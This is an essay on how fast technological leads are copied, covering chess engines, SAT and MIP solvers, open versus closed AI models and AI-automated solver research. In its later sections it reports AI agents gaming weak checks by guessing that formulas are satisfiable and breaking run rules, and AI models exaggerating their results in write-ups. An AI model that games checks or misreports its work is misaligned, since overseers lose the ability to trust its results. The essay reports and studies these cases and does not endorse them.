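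The fastest way to catch up is to copy the code. Without the code, a rival can rebuild the program from a published paper, but has to work out any details the paper omits. If there is no paper, the rival may still learn that a certain approach works and rediscover the method. Knowing that the approach works is valuable because researchers spend much of their time on ideas that fail.

### Chess: disassembly, a paper and a borrowed network

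Vasik Rajlich released the first version of the chess engine Rybka in December 2005, six months after Fabien Letouzey had published the source code of Fruit, one of the strongest engines of the time. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association ruled that Rajlich had copied from Fruit and stripped Rybka of its world titles. Some programmers disputed the ruling and argued that Rajlich had reused ideas rather than code.

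Rajlich sold Rybka without its source code, but buyers could disassemble the program into readable instructions. In May 2009, nine months after Rybka 3 came out, anonymous programmers posted the source code of a very strong program called Ippolit. Rajlich called it a disassembled Rybka 3. Robert Houdart released Houdini in May 2010 and acknowledged taking ideas from Ippolit and Stockfish. Early in 2011, Houdini beat Rybka 4 in a 40-game match. The large jump in strength with Rybka 3 therefore kept Rajlich ahead for a little over two years. Stockfish, whose code is public, overtook Houdini by about 2014.

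DeepMind never released AlphaZero, the chess successor to AlphaGo Zero, but its December 2017 paper described how the program learned by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish. A month later, volunteers led by a Stockfish programmer started Leela Chess Zero to rebuild AlphaZero. In May 2019, 17 months after the paper, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the main computer chess championship. Leela probably caught up with AlphaZero before then, because the Stockfish it beat was much stronger than the version AlphaZero had played.

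Neural evaluation took longer to reach chess, even though Yu Nasu published the method for shogi in 2018. A leading shogi program that adopted it already used a search adapted from Stockfish's, so moving the network to chess was fairly easy. Hisayori Noda did this in 2019 as an experiment, but few people paid attention until tests in mid-2020 showed how strong the result was. Stockfish adopted the network that August, and its commercial rival Komodo had a neural version by November. The method took more than two years to get from shogi to Stockfish and, once it was known to work, about three more months to reach Komodo.

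### SAT: winners built from earlier winners

The SAT competition deliberately makes copying easy. Solvers in the main ranking must have public source code and a written description (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, *SAT Competition 2020*, 2021). Since 2009 the organisers have also encouraged small modifications of an established solver, limited in 2020 to 1,000 changed characters.

Each winner from 2017 to 2019 was a modified version of the previous year's winner. Froleyks and colleagues list 19 teams for 2020, eight of which had started from the 2019 winner. The 2020 winner, Kissat, had new code, but most later winners modified Kissat or added a preprocessor to an existing solver. Eight of the ten winners from 2017 to 2026 built on another team's program.

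Developers of leading solvers could keep their code private in the early SAT competitions. According to Johannes Kepler University's *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002*, the solver Forklift came first in 2003 and 2004, and researchers who later wanted to test it could not get a copy. MiniSat won in 2005 with the SatELite preprocessor. Secrecy may have helped Forklift stay ahead for an extra year, but it also prevented others from building on the program.

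Kissat's developers won again in 2024 even though solver code is public, so skill at improving a solver can give a team an advantage that lasts longer than any one technique. The margins are small, however. In 2025 the winner solved only six more problems than the previous year's Kissat.

### Commercial optimization: secret code, mobile people

The companies that sell LP and MIP solvers keep their code secret. Even so, *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gurobi's first version, released in 2009, was roughly as fast as CPLEX 11, from 2007. Gurobi was then only about a year old, but its three founders had all worked on CPLEX, so they knew which ideas were worth programming and which had failed.

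Chinese companies caught up without that advantage. Cardinal Operations released its LP solver COPT in May 2019, Alibaba released MindOpt in August 2020, and Huawei announced OptVerse in September 2021. Each ranked first on an LP benchmark run by Mittelmann when it was first released. COPT could not solve integer problems until 2021, but it now leads Mittelmann's main MIP benchmark, followed by two Huawei solvers.

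These rankings overstate the achievement, because CPLEX and Gurobi no longer take part in the benchmarks. Huang's co-authors on the survey also include two people with a stake in the comparison. Dongdong Ge co-founded Cardinal Operations, and Wotao Yin has led the laboratory behind MindOpt. Still, the newcomers took only a few years to become serious competitors to companies with three decades of experience.

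Open-source MIP solvers have done worse. For two decades they have remained several times slower than the best commercial ones, even though their developers read the same papers. MIP software improved by 22% a year from 2001 to 2020, and at that rate a fivefold difference in speed equals about eight years of progress. Much of a MIP solver's speed comes from many small decisions that no paper describes, and companies can pay experts to spend years on them.

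### Reasoning models after late 2024

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a program practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI did not publish the details and hid most of the model's reasoning from users.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 with a paper and the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives R1's lag behind o1 as 130 days. Within a week of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley had used the paper's method to teach a small model to solve number puzzles for about $30. A small demonstration is far easier to produce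 than a competitive model, but it shows how much a paper can speed up copying.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models run only on servers belonging to their developers or partners. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models is a convenient measure of how quickly advances become available to everyone. It overstates how long rivals need, because another developer of closed models may catch up sooner. It also excludes models that laboratories are using privately but have not yet released.

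Estimates of the lag depend on the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a set of tests that included some private ones. The results DeepSeek chose to report put it about two months behind. Similarly, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 on public ones. Private tests are the better guide because developers can tune a model to a public test, as solver developers do with public problem collections.

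The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day an open model is released and grows until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on a broad index when its weights came out in November 2026. By 3 December, Raschka put it 93 days behind because no better open model had appeared.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from January to May 2026. The average was four months when an open model counted as matching a closed one if it was not significantly worse, and six months when it had to score strictly higher. The six-month figure is probably closer to the truth, because the average gap was 8 points on an index that has recently risen by 14 points a year, which is equivalent to nearly seven months.

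The following table also includes an estimate from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and four estimates from tests of hacking skill. These four come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and two publications by Britain's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

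| Open model | Tests | Tester | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release | broad index | Raschka | 2 |
| Amazon Ergo, on release | broad index | Raschka | 6 |
| Best available, January–May 2026 | broad index | Epoch AI | 4–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | mixed, some private | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | mixed, some private | CAISI | 6 |
| Leading open models | length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 |
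| GLM-5.2 | hacking | CAISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | AISI | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.3 | hacking | Barry | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | hacking | AISI | 5 |

It is not clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026 and has broadly held since. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for 2023 to 2025, and its figure for 2026 is slightly higher. On a measure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, but about seven months to match GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

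### Training on a rival's answers

Some of this catching up may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In early 2025, a Stanford-led team trained an open model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. Training took less than half an hour on 16 GPUs, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Stockfish's developers similarly train its network on data from Leela, with permission.

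In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say that DeepSeek used it to train R1.

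The accusers are competitors and a rival government. DeepSeek's researchers have denied that R1 learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though they accept that the web text used to train its base model probably included AI-written answers. If the agencies are right, distillation partly explains why R1 came out 130 days after o1, and DeepSeek would have taken longer to rediscover the method unaided.

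For a forecaster, the main difference between distillation and copying a method is that the leader can cut off distillation. A company that stops selling access to its best model also stops rivals from training on its answers. Rivals who have understood the method can continue without access and may even overtake the leader, as Houdini and Stockfish overtook Rybka.

Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind on a broad index, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far below the newest closed models at developing programs that exploit security flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason, which is plausible because closed models often refuse such requests and so give a copier fewer answers to learn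 from. Another possible reason is that the closed models had just made unusually large gains in hacking, which any follower would have needed time to match.

### What makes a lead last

The lead times below are approximate, because "matched" means different things in different fields.

| Advance | Matched by | Time | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's neural evaluation, 2020 | Komodo | 3 months | known method |
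| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | rediscovery, perhaps distillation |
| Leading SAT solver | next year's winner | 1 year | public code |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Fine Art | about 1 year | paper |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Leela | at most 17 months | paper |
| CPLEX 11, 2007 | Gurobi | about 2 years | former CPLEX developers |
| Rybka 3, 2008 | Houdini | about 2 years | probably disassembly |
| British version of RSA, 1973 | RSA | 4 years | independent discovery |
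| Attack known to IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir | about 16 years | independent discovery |

Secrecy lengthened leads most when outsiders did not know there was anything to copy. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a method equivalent to RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors, and GCHQ kept this secret until 1997. IBM's designers of the DES cipher knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small differences between messages spread through a cipher. They kept it secret at the NSA's request, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack only in 1990. Hiding a method while selling the product gives much weaker protection, as Rybka and o1 show. AI companies may therefore gain longer leads from discoveries they use only internally.

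Leela was delayed because its volunteers had to collect practice games on home computers, whereas DeepMind had used 5,000 specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's. But the computation needed to match a fixed level of performance falls quickly. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months later, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated training computation. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and any distillation would have reduced the computation needed to train Kimi, but a follower clearly does not need to use as much computation as the leader.

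Private data can also protect a lead, though it did little in chess, where a program can generate its own games. It should matter more for skills that an AI learns from company records or from how customers use it. Unwritten know-how seems to best explain the long lead of commercial MIP solvers over open-source ones. Gurobi's founders took that know-how from CPLEX when they left, so such a lead can end when a few people change jobs.

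### Could a lead of months be enough?

Most of these leads come from periods of ordinary progress. If AI greatly speeds up research, a few months might be enough for one company to pull far ahead. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times faster and its closest rival is four months behind. In those four months, the leader would make 40 months of progress at today's pace. If the rival's research and copying also became ten times faster, the lead would shrink to about 12 days, which would still equal four months of progress at today's pace.

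If AI research became ten times faster, a leader could pull away unless copying sped up too. Rivals can use open-weight models in their own research, and these are only months behind the best. But building data centres would not become ten times faster just because research did, and a leader with a chance to pull away would have good reason to stop releasing models and papers. The historical lags are therefore weak evidence about a period of very fast progress, especially since most of the leaders in this record sold their programs or published their methods.

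A short lead can also matter at today's pace if the leader can do something irreversible with it. A government six months ahead in codebreaking can read messages it has already recorded, and its rivals cannot undo that by catching up. The same delay can help defenders. AISI describes the lag in hacking skill as time to fix vulnerable systems before anyone can download a model able to attack them.

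## What changes when AI does the research

People did nearly all the research behind the records described so far, and the number of people working on a problem usually grows slowly. If an AI system could do a researcher's job, its owner could run thousands of copies around the clock, each perhaps thinking faster than a person. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to future ones, as Grace warned in 2013. She suggested studying how progress in existing fields depends on effort, so that forecasters could estimate what happens when the effort changes.

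### When software improves its own researchers

Economists have a standard formula for this, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of whole economies:

growth rate of A = c × R^L × A^(−B)

Here A is the level of software, for example how much a program can do with a fixed amount of computing, R is research effort, and c is a constant. L measures how much extra effort helps at any given time. If L is 1, twice as many researchers make A grow twice as fast. If L is 0.5, A grows only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because the researchers duplicate each other's work. B measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If B is 1, each doubling of A halves its growth rate unless research effort rises.

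A can keep growing at a constant rate only if R^L rises as fast as A^B, which means:

growth rate of A = (L ÷ B) × growth rate of R

L/B is therefore the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, R. When people do the research, R grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the software, and the software improves as R grows.

Now suppose that AI programs do all the research on better AI, using a fixed stock of computers. A program that is twice as efficient lets its owner run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives:

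growth rate of A = c × A^(L − B)

If L/B is above 1, each improvement makes the next come sooner. If L/B is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the research force, and progress slows. The table shows how long each doubling of A takes when L is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | L/B = 2 | L/B = 1 | L/B = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
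| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 16 days | 12 months | 23 years |
| First ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

With a ratio of 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in the first 3.4 years. Something would stop this in practice, such as a limit on how good an algorithm can be, so the formula can describe only the early part of such a period.

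### Estimates of the ratio

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated L/B for five kinds of software. The range for Stockfish in the table follows from the paper's standard error of 0.15.

| Software | Central estimate of L/B | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
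| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Only AI software can supply more AI researchers, so the two machine learning figures are the most relevant, and both central estimates are above 1. But they rest on little evidence. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For each of the other four, including the two in machine learning, they had a single overall rate of progress and measured research effort by counting people who had published on the subject.

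The Stockfish data show that relying on a single growth rate can be misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while testing grew by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full series. The central estimates for the other four are mostly close to what this division gives. If division overstates their ratios by as much as it does for Stockfish, only the SAT estimate stays above 1.

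The SAT estimate is also the least reliable, because it assumes that solvers double in efficiency every two years. That rate was inferred from the time-leap test, which found that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, and from a two-year doubling time for hardware. Grace's competition data imply a doubling every 3.3 years, which would cut the simple ratio for SAT from 4.2 to about 2.5.

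The chess estimate may err in the other direction. To convert Elo gains into efficiency gains, Erdil and colleagues assumed that doubling a program's speed adds about 99 Elo points. The Stockfish developers' test described earlier found about 73. With that figure, the same rise in Elo counts as more doublings of efficiency, and L/B goes from 0.83 to about 1.1. Changing this one conversion rate is therefore enough to move the estimate from the best available data across the threshold.

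A sudden rise in research effort can speed up progress for a while even if the ratio is below 1. For Stockfish, L is about 0.39, so ten times as much testing would make the program improve about 2.5 times as fast at first. Progress would slow to its old pace once Stockfish had become nearly seven times as efficient.

This calculation treats AI as a larger number of researchers working at the old speed. If the same researchers worked ten times faster and their experiments also ran ten times faster, progress would be ten times faster whatever the value of L. How much AI speeds up research therefore depends heavily on whether experiments can speed up as much as the researchers do.

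### Solvers improved by AI

SAT solving provides some of the best direct evidence, because AI systems have worked on solvers at an increasing scale. *AutoSAT* had a language model rewrite some of the rules of thumb in a simple solver. The resulting solver beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 problem sets and Kissat on four.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on many kinds of algorithm. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. The system also sped up an important step in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by about 1%.

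AlphaEvolve changed at most a few hundred lines of code in a single file. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, extended the approach to entire SAT solvers with a system called SATLUTION, starting with five open-source solvers from the 2024 competition. In each round, one AI model planned changes and another wrote them. The new version had to compile and give correct answers on 115 easy formulas. It was then tested on harder formulas, and separate programs checked every solution and proof. Versions that passed both tests ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition, spread over 800 machines, and the results went back to the planning model.

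After about 70 rounds, Yu and colleagues tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which the system had not used. On the same machines, the solvers finished:

| Solver | 2025 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best three SATLUTION versions | 347, 345 and 344 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, the 2025 winner | 334 |
| Kissat, essentially unchanged since 2024 | 331 |

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) points out that the developers of the 2025 winner, which Yu and colleagues describe as human-designed, had also used language models to improve it. Kissat is therefore the better benchmark for human work, and SATLUTION's best version solved 16 more problems than Kissat. That gain took about one year. It equals 3.4 years of progress at the pace of 2008 to 2018, when winners gained 4.7 problems a year on a different set, and about one year at the faster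 pace of 2018 to 2021. So SATLUTION's discontinuity was between zero and two and a half years.

People also did a good deal of the work. Yu and colleagues wrote the checking and scoring programs and detailed rules for the AI. In an early trial of 20 rounds without those rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower than before. The system often got stuck when it ran fully automatically, so people stepped in to deal with crashes and wrong answers. In later rounds they also chose the general direction. The AI was good at programming but had few ideas about SAT solving.

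### A solver for every kind of problem

Green and colleagues went further in 2026 by having AI agents write solvers from scratch. They used 189 families of formulas from two decades of competitions, each from a single source, such as one type of circuit check or puzzle. For each family, an agent saw 80% of the formulas and had two hours to write a solver for that family alone. Green and colleagues tested the solver on the remaining 20% against whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the formulas the agent saw.

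The specialised solvers scored better on 121 of the 189 families. The average improvement was fivefold, including the time needed to check the answers, and about 14% of families improved at least a hundredfold. Each solver cost $37 on average. As in the MIP comparisons, the largest ratios depend partly on the penalty for unsolved problems.

The agents found no new algorithms. They recognised what problem a formula encoded and applied a known method that suited it. For instance, one family of formulas encodes the question of whether a given number of rooks can stand on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general-purpose solver works only with true/false variables and may search for a long time. The specialised solver detects the chessboard structure, counts the rooks and the rows, and proves at once that there are too many rooks.

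At the pace Grace measured, a fivefold improvement in SAT solving takes almost eight years and a hundredfold improvement about 22. By that measure, the average improvement would be a fairly large jump, and the jumps on about 26 individual families of formulas would be larger than AlphaGo's. The comparison favours AI, though, because it sets specialised programs against general ones. People could have written most of these specialised programs years ago, but few users had enough formulas of one kind to justify paying an expert for months. At $37, more users could justify the expense.

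The gain also shrinks in real systems. Green and colleagues put specialists into five such systems, and the specialists were faster than the existing tools on new tasks in only two. Some of the other systems had faster methods of their own, or reused work from one formula to the next in ways the specialists did not support.

Green and colleagues report that a solver combining over a hundred early specialists won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. They list satsuma with Kissat as the overall winner, so "SAT track" seems to mean the ranking for formulas that have a solution. AI-generated solvers have their own ranking and cannot win the regular prizes, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

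When AI works on a mature general-purpose solver, the gains are smaller. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents adjust the settings of a leading solver for logic problems that also involve numbers and other kinds of data. On problems the agents had not trained on, the tuned solver found 7.8% more verified solutions for the 2026 competition problems and 6.8% more for the 2025 ones.

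### Tests of AI research on AI

Better SAT solvers do not produce more AI researchers, so the feedback in the formula depends on whether AI can improve AI. Two tests from October 2026 give different impressions of whether it can.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but they already knew about it, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

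*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the narrower skill of choosing which experiments to run. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

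The results are compatible, because a researcher can be good at well-defined tasks and still fail to come up with new methods. SATLUTION had the same weakness. The most valuable advances in machine learning, such as the transformer, were new methods, and the evidence that AI can invent them is still weak. That may soon change, given how quickly the TasteVal results improved and how many open mathematical problems AI solved in the autumn of 2026.

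### Waiting for experiments

The most common objection to predictions of explosive progress is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. If AI did all the thinking instantly but experiments took as long as before, it would spend all its time waiting for results.

The SAT projects show how large this effect can be. In the work by Green and colleagues, the agents' work took 27% of the running time and testing took the rest, so infinitely fast agents would have made the project only 1.4 times faster. In SATLUTION, each round took at least 5,000 seconds because some problems always ran to the time limit. Seventy consecutive rounds therefore needed at least four days, however fast the AI planned and wrote code. Computing for the tests also cost $9,000 to $13,500, compared with about $1,900 for the AI models.

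Compute is likely to constrain machine learning research more than work on SAT solvers or chess engines, since one large training run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. Small experiments use less, but a researcher limited to them might have underestimated the transformer.

Laboratories can work around the bottleneck by running experiments side by side, stopping unpromising ones early, testing most ideas on small models first and choosing experiments better. Using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently is as good as having 2.3 times as much of it, which at Stockfish's value of L would make progress almost 40% faster. More efficient training methods also reduce the computing power needed for experiments of a fixed size, but this helps less if laboratories need ever larger experiments to learn about their newest models.

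The estimates of L/B do not settle how serious the bottleneck is. The Stockfish estimate uses the number of tests as its measure of research effort, so it describes the returns to more experiments rather than to more thinking. The other estimates count people and leave out computing power, which Erdil and colleagues mention as a possible source of error. If better hardware was also making experiments cheaper over those years, some of the progress credited to more researchers came from the hardware, and the returns to adding AI researchers without more computers would be lower than estimated.

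### Easy gains and easy scoring

Another objection is that AI will quickly find the improvements that people overlooked and then slow down. SATLUTION improved fastest in its first five to ten rounds, partly by combining the strengths of the five original solvers, and gained less in each later round. It passed the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems only after about 50 rounds.

The specialised solvers show milder diminishing returns. An agent's first attempt cost about $11 and improved the score 1.7-fold, while a full run cost $37 and improved it 4.4-fold. Halving the score therefore cost about $14 at first and $19 later. But the runs averaged only an hour and a half, and the improvement depended mostly on the family of formulas rather than on how long the agent worked. Once every family has its own solver, a second round of the same work will probably yield much less improvement.

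SAT is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can score every attempt easily and reliably. It can check a claimed solution by plugging in the values, and a small program can verify a proof that no solution exists. Green and colleagues expect their approach to work wherever inputs come in different kinds and both performance and correctness are easy to check. They name data compression as a candidate, since a program can decompress a file and compare it with the original.

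Where the checks are weaker, AI systems tend to exploit them. Without strict rules, SATLUTION's agents tried to guess that a formula had a solution instead of finding one. Yu and colleagues withheld the official competition score until after round 33 so the agents would not learn tricks for raising it. Green and colleagues read the agents' records and found seven runs that had broken the rules. An AI that follows the rules may still struggle to produce the evidence a checker needs. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a competitive logic solver with no human-written code but could not make it output full proofs.

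Choosing how to score designs is itself difficult, because a score based on small problems can favour solvers that slow down badly on large ones, but testing every design on large problems takes a lot of computation. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) used AI agents to improve a physics-inspired type of SAT solver. To address the scoring problem, the agents wrote 42 scoring rules and combined them, giving less weight to rules that disagreed with the rest. On problems with 2,560 variables, the best design needed less than 1/38 of the steps that a tuned version of the original solver needed.

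Only some parts of AI research are easy to score. A program that multiplies matrices can be scored on speed as easily as a SAT solver, and AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time came from this kind of work. It is much harder to measure whether a new training method will still help in a model a thousand times larger. The easily scored parts may therefore progress much faster than the rest, and the rest would then limit the overall pace.

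### Faster progress or jumps?

On broad measures, AI's contributions so far look like ordinary progress, somewhat faster. SATLUTION was at most a few years ahead of trend, and tuning a mature solver added 7 or 8%. The August 2026 comparison of seven series described earlier found no clear acceleration.

AI has made real jumps on narrow problems. It achieved hundredfold gains on some families of SAT formulas and found the attack on HAWK, which was equivalent to 52 years of hardware progress. It also found the theoretical algorithms of autumn 2026, which have not yet made programs faster. Luck also plays a part. Zhang and colleagues ran the same search twice with the same scoring rule. One run produced solvers that could handle problems with 2,560 variables, while solvers from the other could handle only 640.

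If AI makes research much faster, the size of the apparent jumps will depend on how often people measure. Suppose a field starts to make as much progress each year as it used to make in ten. By AI Impacts' formula, a developer who releases one new version a year produces a nine-year discontinuity each time. A developer who releases the same improvements monthly produces twelve nine-month discontinuities a year, none of which would count as even moderate.

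AI could also weaken the averaging that makes software progress look smooth, by improving performance on many kinds of problem at once. Green and colleagues covered 189 families of formulas in a single project, for about $25,000 in AI fees, so improvements that might have taken specialists decades arrived together. The average over that collection jumped by almost eight years' worth of progress. However, most of the specialised solvers don't accept formulas from other families, so a user with a new kind of problem gains nothing until an agent writes another solver.

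## Whether software is a closer analogue to AI than physical records

Much of the evidence that technology can jump comes from ships, bridges and weapons. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora and a bounty on its website, and others from an image search for abrupt graphs. It then pursued the cases with usable data. In 2019 it had still not finished investigating around fifty of the suggestions.

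The 38 trends AI Impacts studied cover about 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of which were a century or more. Many occurred in trends too sparse or irregular to support a firm forecast. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century that clearly broke with an established trend, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends.

The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a different sample of 50 technologies, 12 of which had big jumps. Its author estimates that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Someone who replied to the essay thought this estimate was reasonable but possibly too high.

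Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discussed what might have caused the ten events.

| Event | Record | Jump (years) | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height | over 1,000 | start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | ship size | about 400 | one engineer's ambition |
| Atlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | message speed | 2,085 and 1,335 | messages no longer went by ship |
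| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 | a weapon meant to frighten Paris from afar |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | crossing speed | 351 | aircraft range reached the width of the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | span | over 100 | new theory of bridge design, busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight | about 7,000 | new physics, huge spending, critical mass |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed across the Atlantic | about 500 | an unpowered flight that long has to be very fast |
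| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | temperature | 140 | new class of materials |

The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aircraft flew faster and further every year after 1903, but they could not compete with ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first aircraft to do so flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed appeared in the record for crossing speed all at once.

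The number field sieve also had to pass a threshold, but it produced no such jump, because the number of steps it took determined both when people adopted it and how much it helped. A jump like the Atlantic flight occurs only when one weakness keeps a technology out of use while its other qualities improve. For example, if an AI agent worked a hundred times faster than a person but made too many mistakes to work alone, users would gain all of its speed at once when it became reliable enough.

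Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Software has not followed this pattern consistently. The top chess rating hardly moved for five years after its jump in 2008, while Go programs kept improving quickly after AlphaGo.

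### Size records and performance records

Part of the difference between physical technology and software may come from what people measured. AI Impacts separated features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well a product does its job.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
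| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer can break a size record by sacrificing other qualities. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. Shipowners wanted profitable transport, and few had been trying to build the largest ship possible.

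Solver speed and chess ratings are closer to product performance, because developers work directly on improving them. None of the six product performance trends had a jump equal to a century or more of progress, and neither did the main solver and chess benchmarks. Six trends is a very small sample, but it suggests that whether people were already trying hard to improve the measured quantity matters more than whether the technology is physical.

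The software benchmarks also cover too short a period to show that large jumps are rarer in software than in physical technologies. AI Impacts found an average of one large, clear jump per thousand years of a trend's history. The series for SAT, LP, MIP, chess, Go, factoring, image recognition and language models add up to roughly 230 years, so at that rate we would expect about 0.25 jumps. Software developers set records more often than shipbuilders, so comparing jumps per record may be fairer than comparing jumps per year. About 1.4% of new data points in the AI Impacts trends were large, clear jumps. At that rate, a hundred software records would include only one or two, so finding none in the benchmarks is only weak evidence that software is different.

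### Arguments for and against the comparison

The main argument for comparing AI with other software is that developers improve both in much the same way. They can test an idea without building a factory and copy the result at almost no cost, so even small improvements are worthwhile. Stockfish's developers, for example, can release a change that adds a few rating points, whereas a bridge would have to be rebuilt to become 3% longer.

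Being easy to copy does not guarantee that software improves smoothly, though. A physical invention often spreads slowly because factories have to produce it, while every user can download a new program. A much better method can therefore take effect sooner after someone discovers it.

In an online discussion, one critic of Grace's 2013 sample called fields like SAT and factoring only weakly analogous to work on general thinking abilities. The critic argued that hundreds of researchers in those fields go very deep into specific problems, while progress in AI comes more from creative pioneers who find a new way to frame a problem and a fairly simple design that solves it. The critic wanted data on younger fields of computer science, and suggested asking researchers how much recent breakthroughs had surprised them, as a clue to how many might remain.

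Younger fields had some large advances. Chaff, which came five years after the invention of clause learning, roughly doubled the number of SAT problems solved, and attackers weakened nearly half of the new schemes in NIST's competition. But jumps in young fields, including Chaff's, are hard to measure because there is little earlier progress to compare them with.

It is also unclear whether AI still counts as a young field. Large companies have been refining the transformer for years, much as solver companies refined the simplex method. A completely different design could put researchers back at an early stage.

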